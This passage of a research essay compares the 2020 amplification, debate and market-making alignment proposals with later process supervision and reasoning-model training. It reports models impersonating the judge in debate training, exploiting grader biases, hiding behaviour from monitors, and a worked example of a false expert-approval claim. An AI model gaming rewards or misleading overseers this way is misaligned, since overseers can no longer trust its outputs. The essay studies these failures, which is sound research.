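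Google DeepMind's researchers did train on adversarial debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Neither the judge nor the training had access to the right answers. The comparison was with a model trained only to convince the judge:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
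|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain from adding a critic was small, but it lasted: accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the model's reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. Stable accuracy matters because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

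In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. A 150-word limit solved this, but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think debate training probably leads models to manipulate the judge by default. Adv could also learn manipulation in market making, where no opponent answers it.

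Debate also helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 models debated claims about little-known technologies. About half the judges began with a false belief about the technology. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while consultancy produced no improvement. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

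Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their test (p = 1.0) gives no evidence for this.

These findings are also relevant to amplification, because an amplified overseer is a weak judge with a stronger helper. Asking M about an answer helps the human only if M can spot errors that the human can't and the human checks what M says. Ought's judges had difficulty with this checking even when each saw only one step.

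People kept working on debate despite its costs, weak early results and tendency to teach manipulation, so the same problems were probably not enough to stop work on the other designs.

### Unclear training setups

Developers may not have built these designs because nobody had fully described them. If so, we would expect experimenters to have left out the unclear parts, and the vaguest designs to have had the fewest tests.

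The catastrophe penalty was the least clear part of all four designs. It comes from relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer uses descriptions of situations to estimate the risk of catastrophic behaviour. Nobody appears to have built this as Hubinger described it, though researchers have built two related things.

The first was ordinary adversarial training, which uses actual inputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to make a story generator that never described injuries to its characters. They trained a classifier to filter out sentences in which someone got hurt. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained it on those examples. One tool that helped the contractors highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements.

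Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures were milder, with more implied injuries and fewer direct ones. But contractors could still find them after about half an hour of searching, which is not much protection for a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

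Ziegler and colleagues had also chosen a task that was easy to oversee, because anyone can recognise an injury in a sentence. The relaxed version would have needed someone to judge from the classifier's internals how it would treat sentences nobody had written yet.

Latent adversarial training is closer to Hubinger's proposal, since neither requires finding an actual input that causes the failure. An attacker changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to make a harmful response likely. The model is then trained to respond safely anyway.

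By 2026 it had become a standard defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) calls it one of the most effective defences, but notes that it can make models less useful and needs large collections of harmful prompts. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the defence covers only a limited range of harmful behaviour, and proposes a broader version.

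*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for harmful prompts by training a model on fewer than 100 statements about personality traits. The model resisted attacks about as well as models trained on more than 150,000 examples. The later paper on personality traits used 66 statements and reported that almost no attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard test, when tried as direct requests and with five kinds of jailbreak.

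This is progress on jailbreaks, but it has no overseer to estimate how likely a situation is or to inspect the model for signs of a hidden aim. The altered activations also need not correspond to anything that could happen in deployment. A model that refuses every harmful request during training might still be deceptively aligned, which was Hubinger's main worry.

Even a working overseer could make things worse, because researchers have found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

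The lack of a workable penalty is a good explanation for why nobody has built the designs as specified, but it doesn't explain why nobody has trained simpler versions. Hubinger's version of debate also relied on inspecting the models' internals, and debate researchers left that part out and trained the rest. Someone could have done the same with market making, whose two basic losses can each be written in one line.

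The other designs more closely fit the expected pattern, in which clearer designs get tested more. Approval-based amplification has a clear training signal, and researchers have tested a good part of it. The two designs that combine imitation with a reward leave the environment, the loss weights and much else to the developer, and nobody seems to have tried either. But there is no record of a researcher starting on one of them and giving up because the description was too vague.

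### The departure of the proponents

Proposals often depend on a few people who care about them. If that is why these designs were never built, work on them should have tailed off as those people moved on, while debate kept its supporters.

The dates fit fairly well. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, then joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Hubinger had moved to Anthropic by January 2024. Ought spent the year before August 2022 building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Asked whether anyone else was still studying how to divide up reasoning, Ought was unsure but named a few interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

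Debate, meanwhile, had the support of several large organisations. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University were working on it in 2023, and Google DeepMind published studies in 2024 and 2026. The UK AI Security Institute announced in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that its new alignment team would try to expand research on debate dramatically. Smaller groups also worked on it. In *When Debate Fails*, for example, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test a version in which one side proves claims and the other estimates how likely they are.

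Rohin Shah's later work may also help explain why market making was not built. Shah was its most persistent critic in 2020, and later used a large laboratory's resources to work on alternatives, co-authoring both of the Google DeepMind debate studies as well as MONA. Shah has not said that the 2020 discussion was the reason.

This explanation fits market making best, since that proposal had one author and never attracted a team. It fits approval-based amplification less well, because other people took up the idea. It also doesn't account for why the proponents left. They may have moved because other work looked more promising. If so, their departure resulted from doubts about the designs and did not cause the designs to be neglected.

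Hubinger expected most training setups of this kind, including market making, to produce a deceptive model, or at least not the intended one. He also thought inner alignment would be difficult for every proposal he knew of.

Hubinger's doubts are the closest any proponent came to giving a reason not to build the designs. He did not present them as one, though, and they also applied to debate, so on their own they don't explain why debate did better.

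### Absorption into other work

Researchers may have used the designs later under other names. If so, the designs' distinctive parts should appear in later training methods, ideally in papers that cite the original proposals.

Christiano described iterated amplification as a very general framework that combines a procedure for making an agent more capable with a procedure for training a faster agent to match the result. A human wasn't essential to the framework. He thought it quite likely that future training would have this form "even if people never read anything I write". His examples included AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that used its own network to search for better moves and then trained the network to choose them.

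A framework that counts AlphaGo Zero as amplification makes amplification look very successful, but it is too broad to show that anyone absorbed the 2020 designs. AlphaGo Zero came out before Hubinger's list and learned from the rules of Go rather than from human judgement. Christiano said that he had introduced the concept mainly as a tool for analysis and was not trying to claim credit for everything that fitted it. A better test is whether later systems contain the features that set the four designs apart.

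Ought's Elicit is the clearest case, because Ought itself described it as an implementation of its earlier research on dividing up questions. For instance, such a system could divide the question of whether a medical study was double-blind into whether the participants knew who was receiving the treatment and whether the researchers knew. It could then split those questions further, until a model only had to check whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo.

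But Elicit adopted only half of amplification, leaving out distillation. Ought wanted to keep the sub-questions so that people could check each part, and to avoid training the whole system on its final answers. These reasons are part of Ought's separate argument for supervising a model's process.

Approval-based training arguably survives in MONA. But MONA has no amplified overseer that improves along with the model, so approval can work only while the overseer can understand what the model is doing.

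The case for market making is weaker. Nobody seems to have trained a model like M, which tries to predict what a human will end up believing, and that prediction is the most distinctive part of Hubinger's proposal. Recent versions of debate resemble market making in that one model gives an answer, another looks for arguments against it, and people would use only the first model. Elasky and colleagues mention market making in their account of earlier work, but their proposer tries to give a correct solution and defend it rather than predict a human's final belief.

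The closest current practice to the designs that add a reward to imitation is to penalize a model for moving too far from a fixed earlier model, whereas in Hubinger's single-model design the target improves. Developers could have arrived at the fixed version without knowing about amplification, and there is no record that any of them took the idea from Hubinger's list.

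## Process supervision compared with the 2020 proposals

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning or work, not only on the final result. It looks a lot like approval-based amplification, in which an overseer rates one answer at a time. But there are three separate ways in which an old idea might have reappeared:

- Mechanism: the newer method trains a model in the same way.
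- Descent: citations, shared researchers or stated inspiration connect the newer method to the older one.
- Purpose: people use the newer method to solve the same safety problem.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, researchers may reinvent a mechanism without knowing of the original, or take an idea from an alignment paper and use it only to raise benchmark scores.

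### Scoring steps and scoring answers

Suppose Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and 2 loose pens, and gives away half of all her pens. She gives away 7. A model might write either of these solutions:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score for the final answer | Scores by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 14 ÷ 2 = 6 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Lucky | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

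The lucky solution adds where it should multiply and multiplies where it should add, and the two errors cancel. Its last step is correct arithmetic but gets 0, because each step's score here depends on whether all the reasoning so far is correct. Training on final answers would encourage all three steps of the lucky solution and discourage all three steps of the careless one.

Both kinds of error are common. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, in 1,000 solutions by the language model Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right.

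### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought called a system process-based if people understand how it divides up a task and supervise its reasoning steps directly, and outcome-based if developers optimise it as a whole for its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) gave two reasons to prefer process-based systems.

One argument for process supervision was that some important tasks have no outcomes to train on. Nobody can wait decades to learn whether a forecast or a policy was good. If developers could train only on outcomes, AI would improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people or holding their attention. The other argument was that a capable enough system would game whatever measure of outcomes it was trained on. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution were the easiest way to get a high evaluation,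 the system would eventually do that.

One of their examples comes close to approval-based amplification. An outcome-based adviser on business decisions would learn from profits, while a process-based one would learn to choose actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help evaluate them.

Both arguments depend on people being able to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun called this the fundamental problem, and Ought's own experiments had not solved it. They also expected strong pressure towards outcome-based training, because training a whole system for a single metric almost always improves that metric. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had already replaced structured systems with ones trained end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system would reject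 changes that made it harder to understand, but they conceded that this tendency was weaker than the pressure to train for outcomes.

### The first experiments on mathematics

Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Human raters read a problem and a reference solution, and marked the first major mistake in a model's solution. The researchers used the resulting 9,856 step labels to train a step grader, usually called a process reward model. They also trained an answer grader to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer.

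One of the researchers' training methods treated every step as a separate episode. The model generated 96 candidates for the next step, the step grader picked the best, and the model continued from there. They then trained the model to write the chosen steps directly, and repeated the process for up to five rounds.

The table shows how often the models got the answer wrong, and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a grader selected one:

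| Training | Selection | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the answer grader | Answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
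| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a grader, training on final answers produced about as many correct answers as imitation and needed far less human writing, but the reasoning was worse. One solution reached the right number of face masks even though it included the line "there are 2 days in a day".

When a grader was used, the kind of grader made little difference. The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% is much smaller than the disagreement among raters. The answer grader matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that checking the steps was easier for the grader than working out the answer.

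They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cases that worried Ought.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected 800,000 human step labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues, on solutions to the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Their step grader picked a correct solution from many samples for 78% of a representative set of test problems, significantly more than a grader trained on outcomes did. Labelling the most informative solutions first also produced a better grader for the same human effort.

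Step grading succeeded here, but the grader only selected solutions and did not train the model that wrote them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* expressed hope that the method would be "both more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision, but noted that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

### Step graders without human labels

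Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate them automatically. One common method has a model finish a solution many times from a given step, and scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. But a model can sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step. If a step contained "3 + 4 = 8" and the model corrected the mistake and reached the right answer in six out of ten attempts, the step would score 0.6.

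Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared graders on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The scores are out of 100:

| Grader | Source of its step-grading labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd version | Repeated completions | 28.9 |
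| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K version | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Repeated completions and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None, only prompted | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, only prompted | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained by Fan and colleagues | Final answers only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, only prompted | 87.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the two 7B graders, because the other graders differ in size and starting model as well as in their labels. The 7B grader trained on human labels did much better than the one trained on labels derived from completions.

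Fan and colleagues' own grader reasons about a solution, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Although training rewards it only for that last prediction, its score for labelling steps rose from 60.3 to 85.2 with just 3,200 labelled solutions. This fits the 2022 finding that a model can learn to check steps by learning to predict answers.

The same training helped less with agents that search for information and use tools. The grader's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues predict a weaker effect when the correctness of individual steps doesn't determine whether the task succeeds. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is also often unclear whether an agent's action was correct, so graders have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Step grading is therefore least reliable on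 the kind of long practical task Ought wanted it for.

### How developers use step scores

Developers can use a step grader to choose among solutions, guide a search or supply rewards for training. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a cycle in which using a grader produces better data for training the next one.

Using the scores as rewards can teach the model to exploit the grader. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave each sentence of a model's reasoning a reward of 1 if it was faithful to the source text and −1 if it wasn't. The model began writing sentences that were correct but added no information, so the paper added a penalty for them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using learned graders as the main source of reward because models can exploit them.

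The model may also control what counts as a step. In *ExpRL* (2026), a marker in the text separated the steps, and after training with step rewards, many solutions contained one step or none. *ExpRL* mostly attributes this to a length limit, because the number of steps did not collapse in a similar model trained without the limit.

The few published accounts from developers mostly favour grading outcomes rather than individual steps. DeepSeek reported difficulties with step graders when it developed its reasoning model R1. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used only tasks that a program could check, because noise from a learned grader might have dominated training. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents on the quality and factual support of their final responses.

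Some recent systems do reward individual steps. *ABSeeker* (2026) trains search agents on good steps even when the whole attempt failed. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge scores each step of a medical model's reasoning against a rubric that covers, for instance, how well the model appraises the evidence it has found. *Thomson* (2026) reports training first on isolated steps, such as summarising a tool's output, and then on whole tasks. Hubinger preferred the opposite order, with the multi-step reward fading out before training ends.

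### Is it approval-based amplification?

Whether process supervision uses the same mechanism as the 2020 proposals depends on who rates the steps, whether the model helps the rater, whether the rounds repeat, and whether each step gets credit only for its own rating.

In 2022 and 2023 the original ratings came from people, as in Hubinger's design, but those people had no help from the model. Uesato and colleagues instead gave their raters a reference solution, which works only for problems that someone has already solved. Most later graders learn from completions or from other models, so no human judges the steps. Some of these graders write out their reasons before giving a score, which probably makes them better judges but isn't the same as helping a person judge.

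Some versions of process supervision run in repeated rounds. In the 2022 experiment, the step grader stayed fixed while the model improved, whereas Amp(M) is supposed to improve along with M. The survey's cycle is closer to amplification, though it consists of models training models.

The methods differ most in how they assign credit. A per-step myopic method credits each step only with its own score, while ordinary reinforcement learning also credits it with the scores of all later steps.

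Suppose a model is writing a three-step report on whether a bridge is safe. If it opens straightforwardly, each step scores 0.8. If it instead opens by claiming that an expert has already approved its method, that step scores only 0.6, but the grader then becomes more lenient and gives each later step 1.

| Opening | Score of the opening | Sum of all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 0.8 | 2.4 |
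| Claim of expert approval | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Per-step training favours the straightforward opening, while training on the sum favours the false claim because the model gets credit for its effect on later ratings. Both score every step, so a method can be called process supervision whether or not it is myopic. *P2S* (2026) departs even further from per-step credit by averaging the step scores into one reward for the whole response, with more weight on later steps.

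The MONA experiments showed that optimising each step only for its own score isn't enough if that score depends on the final result. A grader trained on completions gives a high score to any step that tends to lead to success, including a trick whose purpose no human would recognise.

The 2022 step-by-step training method kept credit within each step, but its ratings may have included some information about outcomes. Raters could mark a step as a mistake if it had to be undone to reach the right answer, and the model that graded steps started as a copy of the model that graded final answers. Any such information probably did no harm on school arithmetic.

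The closest match is OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books, which predates all of these experiments and which Uesato and colleagues cited as an example of process supervision. It lacked only the catastrophe penalty and the final distillation. Later process supervision kept the step ratings but mostly dropped the amplified human.

There is good evidence that early work on process supervision descended from amplification and debate. Uesato and colleagues' 2022 paper cited iterated amplification, debate and Ought's post, and suggested amplification or debate as ways to help people understand steps they couldn't judge alone. Co-author Geoffrey Irving had co-written the original debate paper, and Jonathan Uesato had led the 2020 work on decoupled approval. Ought thanked both Christiano and Uesato for discussions. OpenAI later cited the 2022 paper. *Thoughts on process based supervision* says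 that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took the idea mainly from Christiano, and treats MONA as a newer name for the same idea.

These links lead back to Christiano rather than to Hubinger's list. The 2022 paper cites nothing by Hubinger, so approval-based amplification and process supervision are better described as separate developments of Christiano's ideas. By 2026 even this shared origin had become hard to see. *PRO-Step* (2026), for example, begins its history of step graders with Lightman and colleagues.

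Early work on process supervision shared the safety aim of the 2020 proposals. Uesato and colleagues argued that rating individual actions removes a model's incentive to influence people now to get better ratings later, and they called decoupled approval a particularly pure form of process supervision. They also cautioned that written steps may not reflect what happens inside the network. A step grader reads only the text, so it can't replace the inspection for deception that Hubinger wanted.

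Later researchers have mostly wanted process supervision to give better accuracy with less computation. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) stated this aim explicitly in *Rewarding Progress*, arguing that step rewards should help a model reach the right final answer, and that trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps may be useful along the way. They supervise steps to optimise for outcomes more efficiently, whereas Ought wanted to supervise steps so that developers would not have to optimise for outcomes.

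### Rewarding progress and market making

Setlur and colleagues score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. A separate model, the prover, takes over before and after the step and finishes the solution many times:

progress = prover's success rate after the step − prover's success rate before it

Training then weights each step by the main model's expected success after that step, plus a multiple of this progress. The main model can't usefully serve as its own prover, because that would be the same as training on outcomes alone.

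A very strong prover doesn't help either. Suppose a step raises the main model's chance of success from 10% to 20%. A prover that gets four attempts and keeps the best one succeeds 34% of the time without the step and 59% with it. With 32 attempts, its success rate rises only from 97% to 99.9%, so the step seems to make almost no difference. Setlur and colleagues found that four attempts worked best for guiding a search. When they used a strong prover's success rate itself as the reward, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

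With suitable provers, reinforcement learning on Google's Gemma models was over 6% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Provers weaker than the model in training could still improve it. Amplification depends on an overseer who remains more capable than the model, but a weak prover is enough here because an answer key defines success.

Market making also rewards a contribution for changing a prediction. Adv earns a reward when its argument shifts M's forecast of a human's final opinion, much as a step in Setlur and colleagues' method earns a reward when it shifts the prover's success rate. This comparison is an interpretation that nobody seems to have published, and it isn't evidence that one method influenced the other. Setlur and colleagues derived their reward from standard ideas in reinforcement learning.

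The two rules treat mistakes differently. Suppose the prover's success rate starts at 0.3:

| Step | Success rate afterwards | Progress reward | Reward under Adv's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Makes a slip | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corrects it and finishes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The progress rewards add up to the final result minus the starting rate, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, however the model divides up its work. So the model gains nothing overall by making a mistake and then correcting it, or by splitting one useful step into several. Adv's rule rewards movement in either direction, so it would reward both the mistake and the correction.

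This arithmetic also shows how easily progress rewards can turn back into outcome supervision. If training credited each step with all the progress that followed, the step's total credit would depend only on the final result and the current success rate. Setlur and colleagues credit a step only with its own progress, but they also reward the model's expected final success, so their method as a whole isn't myopic.

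Several later papers build on this idea. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a step raises the model's own log-probability of the correct answer, and uses this to decide which steps to penalise for length. If a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain is log 0.5 − log 0.2 ≈ 0.92. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) compares the progress from a student model's step with that from a teacher's replacement step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) estimates a similar quantity for agents without training a grader, by comparing a model after reinforcement learning with its reference model.

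In all this work, developers want the model that writes the steps and use the predictor to help train it, whereas in market making they would keep only the predictor.

The target of the prediction matters more for safety. Setlur and colleagues predict whether a solution will match a known answer, which no argument can change, whereas M predicts what a human will believe, so an argument that misleads the human can earn as much reward as one that informs them. Progress rewards would have the same problem if developers used them for questions without an answer key and defined success by a human's final verdict.

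## Reasoning-model training compared with the 2020 proposals

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models mainly with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result instead of supervising each step. The training loop still resembles amplification, because the model spends extra computation on a problem, finds a better answer than it would have given immediately, and learns from it. The two methods differ mainly in how they identify better answers.

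### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but said little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned like this:

1. The developers gave a pretrained language model a question with a known answer, such as a maths problem, or a programming task with tests.
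2. The model wrote 16 separate solutions, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
3. A program rewarded each solution for a correct final answer and for following the required format. Nothing scored the reasoning.
4. Training made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The loop then repeated with new questions.

A solution's weight in training depends on how it compares with the other 15:

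weight = (its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and the format is always correct, each right solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its weight is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. The weight applies to the whole solution, so one that reaches the right answer by luck gets as much credit as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

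Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this. Guo and colleagues had skipped the usual first stage of imitating human solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

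R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers began training the second model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected examples. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

R1's developers also trained smaller models to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

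### The failure of step graders and tree search

Outsiders had expected a more complicated training method. *o1: A Technical Primer* (2024), by Jesse Hoogland, considered four ways OpenAI might have trained o1: keeping only the successful attempts, scoring individual steps, guiding a search through possible continuations, or splicing several chains of thought together. One researcher whose analysis Hoogland drew on considered step scoring the most likely. After R1 came out, Hoogland suggested in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that OpenAI might have used the simplest option, "guess & check". R1 shows that a strong reasoning model needs neither step scores nor search, but it doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained o1.

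DeepSeek had tried both. Guo and colleagues found three problems with step graders:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- The model learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes more computation.

They still thought step graders were good at choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search, but found that the benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the computation.

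Guo and colleagues' experiment with tree search was closer to amplification. They split answers into parts, used a second network to guide a search through possible continuations, trained both networks on the results, and repeated the process. But a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess. When they limited the number of continuations, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The guiding network was also hard to train, so the search did not keep improving from round to round. They said these failures did not rule out either approach as a way to produce good reasoning models.

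### Expert iteration and the answer key

This kind of loop is called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to the board game Hex. A fast neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves. A slow tree search, the expert, uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves. The apprentice then learns to choose the better moves, which improves the next search.

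Christiano and colleagues described iterated amplification as very similar to expert iteration, with the key difference that the search in expert iteration optimises an external objective, such as winning a game. Amplification has no such objective, so the human's way of splitting up questions and combining the answers has to define what a good answer is. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system, for example, has to decide which risks are acceptable. If there were an external measure of quality, Christiano and colleagues wrote, nobody would need a human to split up the question, because an AI could search for whatever worked best.

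In R1's reasoning training, extra thinking amplifies the model, and an answer key or a set of tests determines which attempts it learns from. By the 2018 criterion, this training is much closer to expert iteration than to amplification, even though it has no search tree.

The answer key also does some of the amplifying. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 25% of the time. If its attempts are independent, at least one of 16 will be right 99% of the time, but the model may not know which one. A majority vote among the attempts needs no answer key, so it gives some idea of what the model gains from extra computation alone. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek reported:

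| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | At least one of 64 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

Voting gave R1 about two-thirds of the improvement it would have gained from always choosing the best of 64 attempts. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gained only four points from a vote among 64 attempts. A model that is usually right can therefore amplify itself without an answer key, at least when its answers are short enough to compare.

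Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, had a model reason about questions without known answers and then trained it on its own conclusions. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025) calls such training "sharpening", because it makes the model more likely to give answers it already rates highly. Sharpening depends on the model being better at judging answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap and found that one measure of it grows with pretraining compute.

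Sharpening is more like amplification than R1's training is, because it has no external objective. But its standard comes from the model's own judgement, whereas in amplification it comes from a human's.

R1's training also differs from amplification in keeping the intermediate reasoning. In the example of defending a network, M learned to answer directly a question that had originally taken several sub-questions. R1-Zero's reasoning got longer during training, and the smaller models distilled from R1 learned to imitate its reasoning as well as its answers, so they still go through the slow process before answering.

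### Deep Cogito

The American company Deep Cogito does try to remove the slow process, and it uses the original name. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" and called this an alignment strategy. The company amplifies a model with techniques such as chains of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. It then trains the model to internalise the result, and repeats both steps.

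Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) put more emphasis on distillation. The company trained three of its four new models mainly to give better answers without reasoning first, so that each could predict the conclusion its own reasoning would reach. For the largest model, it also gave feedback on the reasoning itself, to discourage roundabout reasoning. It reported that this model's chains of thought were 60% shorter than those of an updated R1.

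Deep Cogito took the name of Christiano's method, so of the three ways an old idea might reappear, descent is the clearest here. Its distillation is close to what the 2018 paper proposed, but its amplifier has no human who asks sub-questions and combines the answers. Deep Cogito's own example of the loop is AlphaGo, where the external objective is winning.

Deep Cogito also uses the loop for a different purpose. Christiano wanted people to be able to keep supervising the model, whereas Deep Cogito values the method because the overseer's intelligence doesn't limit it. The company says developers need ways to supervise systems much smarter than humans, but its two announcements report benchmark scores and no tests of alignment. It also says it used the method in every domain, including those without checkable answers, but doesn't explain how it identified better answers in those domains during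 training.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses the name "iterated distillation and amplification" in the same broad sense, describing it as a possible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable.

### Grading work without an answer key

R1's developers needed another source of feedback for tasks such as creative writing. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers, and trained a reward model to predict its preferences. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They used 66,000 pairs.

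Part of R1's final training stage resembles approval-based amplification in that the model being trained, M, learns to give answers that an overseer rates highly. But R1's overseer was a fixed model that didn't improve along with M or help a person judge. Guo and colleagues found that training on its ratings for too long could lead to reward hacking, so they used the ratings in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

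Developers still used both kinds of feedback in 2026, training Mellum2 with checkable answers and QUEST with graded responses. Google DeepMind's debate training was closer to amplification because a critic helped the model that judged the solutions.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's improving verifier

R1's training data excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Ten months later, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write proofs by having a verifier grade them. The verifier is a language model that lists a proof's problems and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0.

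Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for giving similar scores. The verifier could still be rewarded if it gave a flawed proof the right score but invented the flaw. The models in approval-based amplification have a similar incentive to name weaknesses that only sound serious. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. When they added its judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

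The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Leaving out the format check, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of its self-assessment

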